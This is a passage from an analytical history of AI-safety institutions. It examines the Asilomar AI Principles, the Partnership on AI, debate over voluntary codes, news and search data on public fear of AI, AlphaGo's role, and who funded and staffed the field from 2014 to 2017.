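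Under the 90% rule, vague principles were more likely to pass because people could accept them for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that researchers shouldn't make strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman machines might arrive very soon, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, defended the vagueness. He told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the goal of "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as they thought about benefits at all.

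The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and five on longer-term issues. In the last group, the signatories called for efforts to plan for and reduce "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. They agreed that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity, but they did not ask anyone to refrain from building it.

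Two principles address competition. Under the first, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Under the second, teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, which was the danger critics had seen in OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind.

These principles go much further than FLI's open letter of 2015, which didn't mention extinction or superintelligence. At least 90% of a group that included well-known AI researchers now supported planning for existential risk. But FLI had chosen whom to invite, so we can't infer from the vote what AI researchers in general believed. The Slate Star Codex writer also suspected that the conference made agreement look stronger than it was. He wrote that the programme attracted sceptics with sessions on weapons and biased algorithms, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Prestigious speakers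 then called for "breaking the taboo" on safety research, and the attendees could see each other applauding.

### What part did AlphaGo play?

AI risk was the main motive only at Asilomar. IEEE's volunteers devoted one of their document's eight sections to superintelligence, and the Partnership's founders concentrated on bias, jobs and public trust. Horvitz also funded a Stanford study of AI whose authors left out the idea of a runaway superintelligence. "It was a conscious decision not to give credence to this", one of them told the New York Times.

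AlphaGo hardly appears in the documents from any of these efforts. The companies' joint press release, which TelecomTV reprinted as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), doesn't mention it. Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) doesn't either, though it was published on DeepMind's own website.

AlphaGo's makers attended the Asilomar conference and people there talked about the program, but that did not make the match a reason for holding the conference. The Slate Star Codex writer remembered people mostly discussing what AlphaGo's strange moves revealed about human players, who had studied the game for centuries and still missed good strategies. AlphaGo was also an example of how hard neural networks are to understand, since DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain the program's decisions to its programmers.

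The best evidence for AlphaGo's influence is DeepMind's position in the Partnership. DeepMind belonged to Google, but it asked to take part separately. The press release named it alongside Google, Suleyman became co-chair, and Parloff reported that Google's seat on the board would go to someone from DeepMind. In the same sentence, he identified DeepMind as the laboratory that had won at Go. The victory had made DeepMind famous six months earlier, and that fame very likely helped.

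No founder gave this as a reason, though, and Suleyman had qualifications besides his part in the Puerto Rico conference. He ran DeepMind's healthcare work, which critics had attacked that spring over its access to 1.6 million British patients' records, so he had a practical reason to care about public trust. AlphaGo probably gave DeepMind more influence within the Partnership, but the five companies had enough other reasons to form it.

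### Did voluntary codes delay regulation?

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil criticized the Partnership before it had a name. In *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, a 2016 post on her blog mathbabe, she complained that the public couldn't see how unnamed insiders at powerful companies were deciding what counted as harm and who suffered it.

Others later accused the companies of using ethics to avoid regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame made this charge in the most detail, in *The Intercept* in 2019. Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which had its own AI ethics programme, argued that companies promoted voluntary principles and accepted mild laws requiring technical fixes in order to avoid laws that would ban or seriously restrict profitable technologies. On this view, a code could serve the companies' interests even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

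The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, made a similar complaint about the group that year. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. He said industry representatives and others wanted the phrase removed, and the group's final guidelines didn't include it. He called this "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced.

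In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI. Access Now had found no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or made them consult campaign groups regularly. It also wanted outright bans on some uses of facial recognition, and didn't expect the Partnership to support them.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, extended the criticism to FLI. They compared its 2017 conference with a 1975 meeting at the same place, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. They argued that both meetings let experts set the terms of the debate before the public could take part. But the biologists' rules soon became conditions for US government research funding, and FLI's principles did not. Blue and Hogan also say the 2017 conference looked at ways to get round regulation. The session description they quote hardly supports this,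 since it is about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI.

Defenders of voluntary codes replied that norms can work without legal force. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the Asilomar conference, told Gizmodo that the United States largely followed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without having signed it, because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. Horvitz said the Partnership's research might help officials see where regulation was appropriate. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, told Congress that member companies could contribute to the Partnership's decisions but never dictate them (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018).

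Lin's example is weaker than it looks, because governments had already negotiated a detailed treaty that defined violations. A failure to develop "beneficial intelligence" is much harder to notice, let alone punish.

The critics are probably right that fear of regulation was one of the companies' motives, since the New York Times reported that fear in the industry before the Partnership's launch. Showing that the codes delayed any law is much harder. Neither the American nor the British government was planning a general law on AI in 2016. Voluntary codes didn't prevent strict law in Europe, where the expert group's guidelines came first and a binding AI Act followed in 2024. The Act bans social scoring, one of the uses Metzinger had wanted to rule out, but exempts military systems. Companies may still have used their place in discussions like the expert group's to make the law milder, as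 Ochigame suggested, but that would be difficult to measure.

### What came of them

The Partnership on AI is still active. In its tenth-anniversary history, *Progress Through Partnership*, it takes credit for a public database with more than 1,000 reports of AI failures and for guidelines on AI-generated media. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the BBC, have described how they applied the guidelines. Its members' conversations also led to a coalition that develops ways to show where a picture or video came from. In 2020 the Partnership opposed a racially biased tool for assessing prisoners, but this was a government system, not a member company's product. Most of its work concerns present-day harms, though in 2023 it published guidance on releasing powerful AI models safely.

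More than 2,000 people had joined IEEE's initiative by the time it published the full edition of its guidelines in 2019, and IEEE later relaunched it as "Global Initiative 2.0". The initiative's clearest practical result is the 7000-series standards.

FLI has kept using the Asilomar principles since the conference. Eventually 5,720 people signed them, about a third of them AI and robotics researchers. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force, and the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) contains the text of another resolution. FLI also quoted the principles in its open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. In 2025 FLI went beyond the principles and called for a ban on developing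 superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for building it.

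## Did public attention to AI risk follow AlphaGo or the earlier warnings?

The fear of losing control of AI was already growing by 2015, before the public had heard of AlphaGo. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 drew attention to Go and to AI, especially in East Asia, but no known study shows that it made people more afraid. Newspaper articles, internet searches and Wikipedia page views give a rough idea of when people became interested in AI and when they became afraid of it. The companies behind the Partnership on AI hoped to calm public fears, including the fear of a superintelligent machine taking over.

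### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analyzed over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", drawn from more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and the spring of 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked which of 15 hopes and fears it mentioned, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

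The newspaper's coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. By 2016 the share of its articles discussing AI was more than four times its 2009 level, according to Fast's own summary on HackerNoon, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s, and fear that AI would take people's jobs had also increased sharply. "Doomsday" was among the subjects most strongly associated with AI between 2010 and 2015.

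AlphaGo could have affected only the last few months of this data. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control, and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from between 2010 and 2015. The fear became more common there too. DeepMind announced AlphaGo after all these posts were written, so the increase can't have been a reaction to it.

However, the trend rests on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on articles about military AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. If the same was true of losing control, some 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. The trend is probably real, since it also appeared on Reddit, but a few articles could change the figure for any single year.

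After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess became one of the subjects most strongly associated with AI in the New York Times, but the newspaper's AI coverage didn't take off until 2009. A famous victory at a board game can therefore change what people associate with AI without starting a lasting boom in interest.

### Other studies of the news

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched a much wider range of American news sources. They found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI, and used lists of phrases to identify four ways of writing about it. The list for one of these, "Killer Robots", included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "autonomous weapons". As a share of AI articles, "Killer Robots" articles peaked in 2015, the year before the match. They mentioned Elon Musk more often than anyone else.

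This peak fits the earlier warnings better than AlphaGo, but it is an imperfect measure of concern about AI risk. Imbrie and colleagues noted that an international campaign against autonomous weapons was especially active in 2015. FLI also published an open letter against such weapons that July, six months after its letter on AI safety. The phrase list doesn't separate concern about these weapons from concern about superintelligence, though people can have one without the other.

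Danger became a smaller part of AI coverage mainly because other AI coverage grew so much. Imbrie and colleagues recorded 96 uses of the "Killer Robots" frame in 2020, when its share was only 0.2%, compared with an average of 53 a year over the whole period. Their percentages imply that about 55,000 of the AI articles were from 2020.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covers 399 articles, classified by hand, that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. The study sampled more articles from years with more AI coverage, so the yearly sample sizes roughly track the growth in coverage. The reported percentages imply samples of 10 articles for 2014, 24 for 2015 and 67 for 2016, so coverage grew by a factor of about 2.4 in 2015 and 2.8 in 2016. AlphaGo probably contributed to the growth in 2016, but coverage had grown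 almost as fast the year before.

The study shows no sign of a surge in fear in 2016. Only 34 of the 399 articles were mainly about threats from AI, and the share that mentioned threats peaked in 2018. The risks that journalists mentioned most were AI's technical shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. When they wrote about threats to human existence, they were usually vague.

The table compares the newspaper samples with Google Scholar counts of academic works that mention two search terms. The counts come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* and *Timeline of AlphaGo*.

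| Year | Newspaper articles in the sample | "AlphaGo" on Google Scholar | "Artificial intelligence safety" on Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 135 | 29,800 |
| 2015 | 24 | 111 | No figure |
| 2016 | 67 | 2,190 | 34,600 |
| 2017 | 123 | 2,980 | 39,300 |
| 2018 | 142 (to mid-September) | 3,730 | 47,300 |

Google Scholar measures researchers' attention, not the public's, and its counts are crude. It lists 111 mentions of AlphaGo in 2015, before DeepMind announced the program, and 683 works on "artificial intelligence safety" in 1980, when hardly anyone studied the subject. The match still produced an obvious jump in mentions of AlphaGo but no similar jump for AI safety, whose count rose 15% between 2012 and 2014 and 16% between 2014 and 2016.

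Other researchers disagree about the overall tone of AI news. Garvey and Maskal found that most coverage between 1956 and 2018 was positive, while Nguyen and Hekman found that four publications became more critical, according to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024). But Nguyen and Hekman looked for risks such as surveillance, biased data and disinformation, so their result is weak evidence about the fear of losing control of AI.

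Many of these studies also depend on the New York Times, which is the main source for six of the most comprehensive ones, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). It supplied 1,475 of the articles that Chuan and colleagues found, about two-thirds of the total if their counts for the five papers are right. (They give a total of 2,485, but the counts add up to 2,211. The difference, 274, is exactly the count for the Los Angeles Times, so they may have included it twice.) When several studies agree, that may partly reflect the decisions of one group of editors.

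### What people searched for and read

Google Trends measures the popularity of a search term relative to all other searches. If *s* is the term's share of all searches in a certain place and week, and *s*ₘₐₓ is its highest share in the period, its score for that week is

100 × *s* / *s*ₘₐₓ

The highest week always scores 100, whether it represents millions of searches or a few thousand. When someone compares several terms, they are all scaled to the highest value among them. Suppose AlphaGo made up one in 1,000 searches in its best week and "AI risk" one in 500,000. "AI risk" would then score 0.2 and look like zero on the chart. Charting "AI risk" alone would make its changes visible, but even small ones would look dramatic.

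Rare terms have other problems. Google bases the scores on a sample, shows terms with very few searches as zero and adds random noise to protect privacy, which it warns is most noticeable for rare terms. Sudden changes can also be hard to explain. Scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025 and fell back just as suddenly on 2 August. Readers of the LessWrong post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* suggested a European consultation on AI rules as the cause, but the consultation's dates didn't fit well.

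Analytics India Magazine's *10 Breakthroughs In Artificial Intelligence That Skyrocketed Its Popularity This Decade* reports that Google searches for AI almost doubled within a month around the beginning of 2016. The timing is too vague to show whether the increase followed DeepMind's announcement in January or the match in March. Google also changed how it collected search data from 1 January 2016, so part of the increase may not be real.

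Just after the match, DeepMind reported on Google's blog that Americans had searched much more than usual for the rules of Go and for Go boards. This suggests that many of them became curious about the game, though DeepMind had no reason to advertise any rise in searches about dangerous AI. In the same post, which History of Information reproduces, DeepMind reassured readers that AGI was still a long way off.

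*Donald Trump, the 45th President of the United States* (2016), a traffic report in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, lists the ten most viewed articles on the English Wikipedia for 6–12 March 2016. AlphaGo played its first three games against Lee that week, but no article about Go or AI made the list. Donald Trump's article came first with 8.3 million views, and the fighter Conor McGregor's came tenth with 817,535. Interest in the match may have been split among several articles, such as those on AlphaGo, Lee and Go. Even so, English-speaking readers paid the match much less attention than its later fame suggests.

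### The difference between East Asia and English-speaking countries

In AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling report that searches for AI and for machine learning jumped at the time of the match in countries where many people searched for AlphaGo, but not in countries where few did. Four of the five places with the most search interest in AI were in East Asia, where Go is popular and has a long cultural history.

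This is the best evidence that the match increased interest in AI, and that it did so only in certain countries. But the researchers grouped countries by how much people searched for AlphaGo, so it's unsurprising that people in the first group also searched for AI that week. Some were probably just looking for news of the match. The researchers also had to leave out China, where few people use Google. As the OECD explains in *Google Trends Data*, its charts set each country's own peak at 100, so they can show when interest rose in two countries but not which country was more interested.

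The match drew its largest audience in China, where DeepMind reported that tens of millions of people watched the games live. It also made the front page of the New York Times. Curran, Sun and Hong found in *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo* that Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present the program as unthreatening, which they attribute to cultural differences and different understandings of Go. The South Korean government reacted similarly, with the president treating the match as a reason to build more AI rather than to fear it.

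It is unclear how long the interest lasted. The ranking that put East Asia ahead dates from at least three years after the match, which may mean that AlphaGo had a lasting effect. But East Asian countries may already have been more interested in AI because of their electronics and robotics industries. American newspapers wrote more about AI in 2017 than in 2016, and more again in 2018, but by then they had many other AI stories to cover.

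### A better test

No known study gives weekly figures for searches about AI risk or *Superintelligence*, or for views of the related Wikipedia articles, but existing public data would allow one. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in October 2014, and Hawking told the BBC that December that it could end the human race. One set of Wikipedia page-view counts runs from September 2014 to August 2016, so it covers both warnings, both open letters of 2015 and AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The counts include views from phones but don't separate people from automated programs.

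A researcher could compare views of the Wikipedia articles on Bostrom's book and existential risk with views of the articles on AlphaGo and Go. *Wikipedia pageviews* describes a fall in total readership in most of the major languages, so raw counts would be slightly misleading, and each article's share of all views would be a fairer measure.

A researcher could run a similar test with news archives by counting the AI articles published each week and how many of them mention extinction, superintelligence or losing control. Suppose that a normal week had 50 AI articles, five of them about danger, and that the week of the match had 200, eight of them about danger. There would have been more articles about danger, but their share would have fallen from 10% to 4%. In that case, the match would have frightened a few more people but mostly interested readers in other aspects of AI. Repeating the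 count in Korean and English newspapers would show whether the two audiences reacted differently.

### Did attention lead to institutions?

The earliest institutions can't have been a response to public alarm. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute existed before newspaper coverage of AI rose sharply in 2009. CSER's founders announced it in 2012, and FLI's founders started work in the spring of 2014, months before Musk's and Hawking's warnings late that year.

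The founders also created much of the attention. FLI organised both open letters of 2015, Hawking advised FLI and CSER, and Musk paid for FLI's grants and co-founded OpenAI. When coverage of danger and new institutions appeared together in 2015, the same small group was often responsible for both. Publicity may still have helped them attract donors and staff. But in their emails about founding OpenAI, Altman and Musk worried about Google, not public opinion. Karnofsky cared how people received *Superintelligence*, but he was mostly watching AI researchers, a very small part of the public.

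Public attention probably mattered more to companies and governments, which have customers and voters. Fast and Horvitz warned that public concern about AI could lead to regulation "with potentially serious repercussions". In September 2016 they released their study, which measured public fear of AI. That same month, Horvitz helped launch the Partnership on AI, which was meant partly to reduce that fear. By then the fear had been growing for several years.

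American legislators became interested later. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* found more than ten times as much activity on AI in the 2017–2018 Congress as in earlier years. Almost all the institutions founded around the time of the match were already running by then.

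## Were the money, people and networks already in place?

When AlphaGo made headlines in 2016, most of the people who founded research institutions on AI risk already knew one another, and their main donors had already started giving. According to the supply-side explanation, these institutions appeared because donors, trained staff and host organisations became available, so similar ones would have appeared in these years without any striking result in AI.

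Every institution needs money and staff before it can open, so a loose version of this explanation can't be wrong. Testing it is useful only where its predictions differ from those of the AlphaGo explanation.

| | If supply mattered most | If AlphaGo mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Grows quickly before March 2016 and no faster afterwards | Speeds up after the match |
| Donors | Mostly the same few as before | New ones arrive |
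| Founders and staff | Mostly people who already knew the field | Many newcomers |

Staffing is the weakest of these tests because someone the match inspired to study AI might not have been ready for a research job until years later.

### Spending before and after the match

The most detailed yearly estimates come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), and the table gives them in millions of dollars. They cover organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Money is counted in the year an organisation spent it, not the year a donor promised it.

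| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and training in reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

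Spending grew by 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016. The forecast, made eleven months after the match, implied growth of 39% in 2017, or 60% if based on the higher total of $10.5 million that the article also gives. The growth rate therefore hardly changed in the year of the match, and the forecaster expected it to fall.

Much of the growth in spending in 2016 also came from earlier decisions. AI Impacts assumed that the winners of FLI's grant competition spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. On grants of about $7 million, that is roughly $2.5 million, well over half of the year's increase. FLI had chosen the winners by July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

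AlphaGo is more likely to explain the growth at companies, since most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016. But companies employed the equivalent of only two or three full-time safety researchers in 2015 and about five in 2016, assuming a cost of $300,000 per researcher.

These figures are rough because the company estimates come from informal conversations and the totals leave out mainstream computer science that might also make AI safer. There are no known totals on the same basis for 2012, 2013 or 2018. For comparison, MIRI's budget in 2009 was about $541,000. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, but it worked from Open Philanthropy's grants, so its estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier totals.

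### A field with very few donors

FLI's grants paid for more than a third of all AI safety spending in 2016. Elon Musk gave about five-sixths of the grant money, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave the rest through Open Philanthropy. If Musk had changed his mind about the donation in January 2015, spending in 2016 would have been far lower, regardless of how AlphaGo performed.

Jaan Tallinn gave less but was often the first donor. He paid for CSER's founding and the Puerto Rico conference, and has given MIRI about $1.6 million in total. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,813 donors in all, but Open Philanthropy alone has given $15.9 million. It started with $500,000 in 2016 and in 2017 added $3.75 million over three years.

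Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was much larger, at $30 million over three years. That $10 million a year exceeded the $9.09 million that AI Impacts had forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017. Counting all of it as safety spending would more than double that total, but most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership that put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. The grant came a year after the AlphaGo match, but the published reasons for it don't mention AlphaGo.

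New donors were slow to arrive. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, told an audience of effective altruists that few other funders had entered the field over the previous year, though he had thought more might, given the growing attention to AGI. Peter Thiel, an early backer of MIRI, seems to have stopped giving in this area after 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. The same page attributes several gifts to MIRI in 2017 to the high price of cryptocurrency, which was unrelated to Go. The main donor outside this small circle was the Leverhulme Trust, which had committed its £10 million before the match.

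All this fits the supply-side explanation better than the AlphaGo one, but the availability of money doesn't explain why some of it went to AI risk. *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of grants by effective altruist organisations, records $2.6 billion since 2012, about 63% of which went to global health. Moskovitz and Tuna could have spent everything on malaria nets, so someone still had to persuade their advisers that AI risk deserved a share.

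### How many people worked on AI safety?

Effective altruism supplied people as well as money. 80,000 Hours, which began in Oxford in 2011, advises graduates on how to do the most good with their careers. Eight of FLI's 37 grants in 2015 went to people or organisations in effective altruism, so the movement was already providing researchers before AlphaGo. Open Philanthropy later paid to increase the supply, and its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships and support for career advice among its grants.

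*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 50 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2015 and 600 in 2025. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. The model used each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so its total for 2010 included 30 safety researchers at DeepMind.

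The resulting graph shows fairly slow growth until about 2020, with no sharp rise around the match. This is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because the method can't detect hiring by organisations that already existed. For example, if DeepMind had tripled its safety team in April 2016, the graph would look the same.

AI Impacts' description of late 2016 is probably more accurate. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Many more people worked on FLI grants, but mostly part-time.

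*A genealogy of AI safety* finds very few events in the field's history before 2012 and a surge from 2015 to 2017. The surge began the year before the match, but this is only a rough guide to timing because the count partly reflects which events the compiler chose to collect.

### The same people in several roles

The table follows six people through the field. All of them were already involved by the end of 2015.

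| Person | By the end of 2015 | In 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Advised Open Philanthropy and reviewed proposals for FLI | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and joined OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Won an FLI grant | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, joined OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Went to Puerto Rico for Open Philanthropy | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and ran a workshop with support from FLI's grants |
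| Daniel Dewey | Worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and helped run FLI's competition | Led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk |
| Victoria Krakovna | Co-founded FLI | Joined DeepMind's safety group |
| Stuart Russell | Advised CSER, helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and won an FLI grant | Founded CHAI and led Berkeley's part of the Leverhulme Centre |

Amodei's part in FLI's grant competition shows how much influence one person could have. He argued for eleven proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did. Four of those won grants, about a tenth of all the winners. Open Philanthropy believed, but wasn't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

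When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy saw its existing relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would help the two organisations talk openly.

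Some overlap was unavoidable. The main groups had perhaps a dozen full-time technical researchers, so any funder that wanted expert advice had to ask people who might later receive its money. The overlap also explains how some institutions, such as CHAI, could start so quickly.

### Competition for researchers

Companies were competing fiercely for deep learning researchers, and a safety mission could help them recruit. OpenAI couldn't match the highest salaries. Its founders already used openness to attract researchers, and a promise that AI would benefit everyone could also attract them.

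Researchers also had some power to ask for safety work, because their employers would have struggled to replace them. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) presents the Puerto Rico conference, the Asilomar principles and the founding of CHAI as results of campaigning by AI researchers. This view gives researchers more credit than one in which donors decided everything. It fits Russell well, since his interest in AI safety long predated any funding for his centre.

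The number of people a safety mission attracted is less clear. OpenAI still had only two full-time safety researchers in July 2017, so if the mission brought in many recruits, most of them worked on something else.

Competition also made the field appear to grow faster than it did. Several researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. AI Impacts noted that, in its spending estimates, a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without necessarily producing more research. Part of the increase in company spending therefore went to hiring people who already worked on AI safety.

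### What the critics say

Critics see the small circle of donors and advisers as a problem in itself. The best-known criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including effective altruism, transhumanism (which seeks to enhance people through technology) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). They argue that the ideals behind the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that supporters of AGI talk about "safety" while avoiding accountability for harming marginalised people. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because people can test such systems properly.

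In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky held most of the ideas it groups together long before 2015, so those ideas alone can't explain the burst of new institutions in 2015 and 2016.

The critics' point about wealth is more useful here. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The spending figures partly support this. A few rich people clearly had great influence over which questions researchers could afford to study, but the figures don't show that anyone suppressed an opinion.

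Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Its members sustain it by recruiting through web forums and career advice, and by reinforcing their ideas through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Drawing on this study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation may end up thinking alike, and recommends that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check.

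Much of this evidence is from the 2020s, and it doesn't all fit 2016. *Whose Safety?* (2026) says the field developed mainly outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar complaint. But in 2016, funding for technical research at universities grew from almost nothing to $1.2 million, more than any other category in AI Impacts' table. Most of the money came through FLI, however, so the donors' priorities still mattered.

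In the online discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought people in the AI risk field had deferred to one another too much and should have criticised the standard arguments more after *Superintelligence* came out. A colleague replied that they remembered people around 2016 puzzling over cryptic remarks from supposed authorities. One rumour was that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected AGI soon, but it was unclear who these people were or how soon they meant. The colleague disagreed with much of Garfinkel's account, though, and remembered a wider range of views.

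Funders can reply that they changed their minds for reasons they published. Karnofsky argued against MIRI's approach for years before he made AI risk a priority. Even then, Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small because it found its research unconvincing, and it openly disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to spread AI widely. A funder that only wanted to help its friends probably wouldn't have published these objections.

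Funding people through personal connections also has a practical justification. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a guide for donors, argues that a new organisation should get more of its money from people who know it well, because outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. Start-ups similarly turn to the public for money only once they have a track record.

Neither reply fully answers the critics, because Karnofsky's technical advisers were also his friends. Agreement among Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and FLI in 2016 was therefore much weaker evidence than if the three organisations had been independent, though their connections don't show that the arguments were wrong.

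### Did deep learning create the supply?

Deep learning mostly hadn't produced the donors' money, so on funding the supply-side explanation remains a rival to the technical one. Tallinn made his fortune from Skype, Moskovitz from Facebook, and Musk from online payments, cars and rockets. Facebook went public in May 2012, a few months before deep learning's breakthrough in the ImageNet contest. Later advances in AI may have made technology shares more valuable, but these donors were already rich.

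Deep learning probably did more for the supply of people. Dewey said in 2017 that university AI and machine learning departments already had people with the right skills for technical safety research. A funder could support professors, who would take on students, and Open Philanthropy was planning fellowships for doctoral students that autumn. But he wasn't sure how to build a field of AI strategy, because no academic subject combined the necessary knowledge of politics, history and machine learning.

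The spending figures fit this difference. Technical spending almost doubled in 2016, while spending on strategy grew by about 60% according to AI Impacts' table, or 20% according to its text. FLI's decision to spend more on technical research could explain some of the gap, but the larger pool of machine learning researchers must have made technical funding easier to use.

A larger pool doesn't explain why anyone in it chose safety. In the discussion with Garfinkel, one participant suggested that successes in machine learning had brought in a younger generation with different views from MIRI's. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher he had named as an example, corrected him. Shah had been studying programming languages before joining CHAI, and said that Christiano and Adam Gleave, another researcher there, hadn't come from machine learning either. He suspected that all of them had turned to machine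 learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought it would be more useful. For these three, at least, deep learning seems to have had more influence on how they worked on safety than on whether they worked on it.
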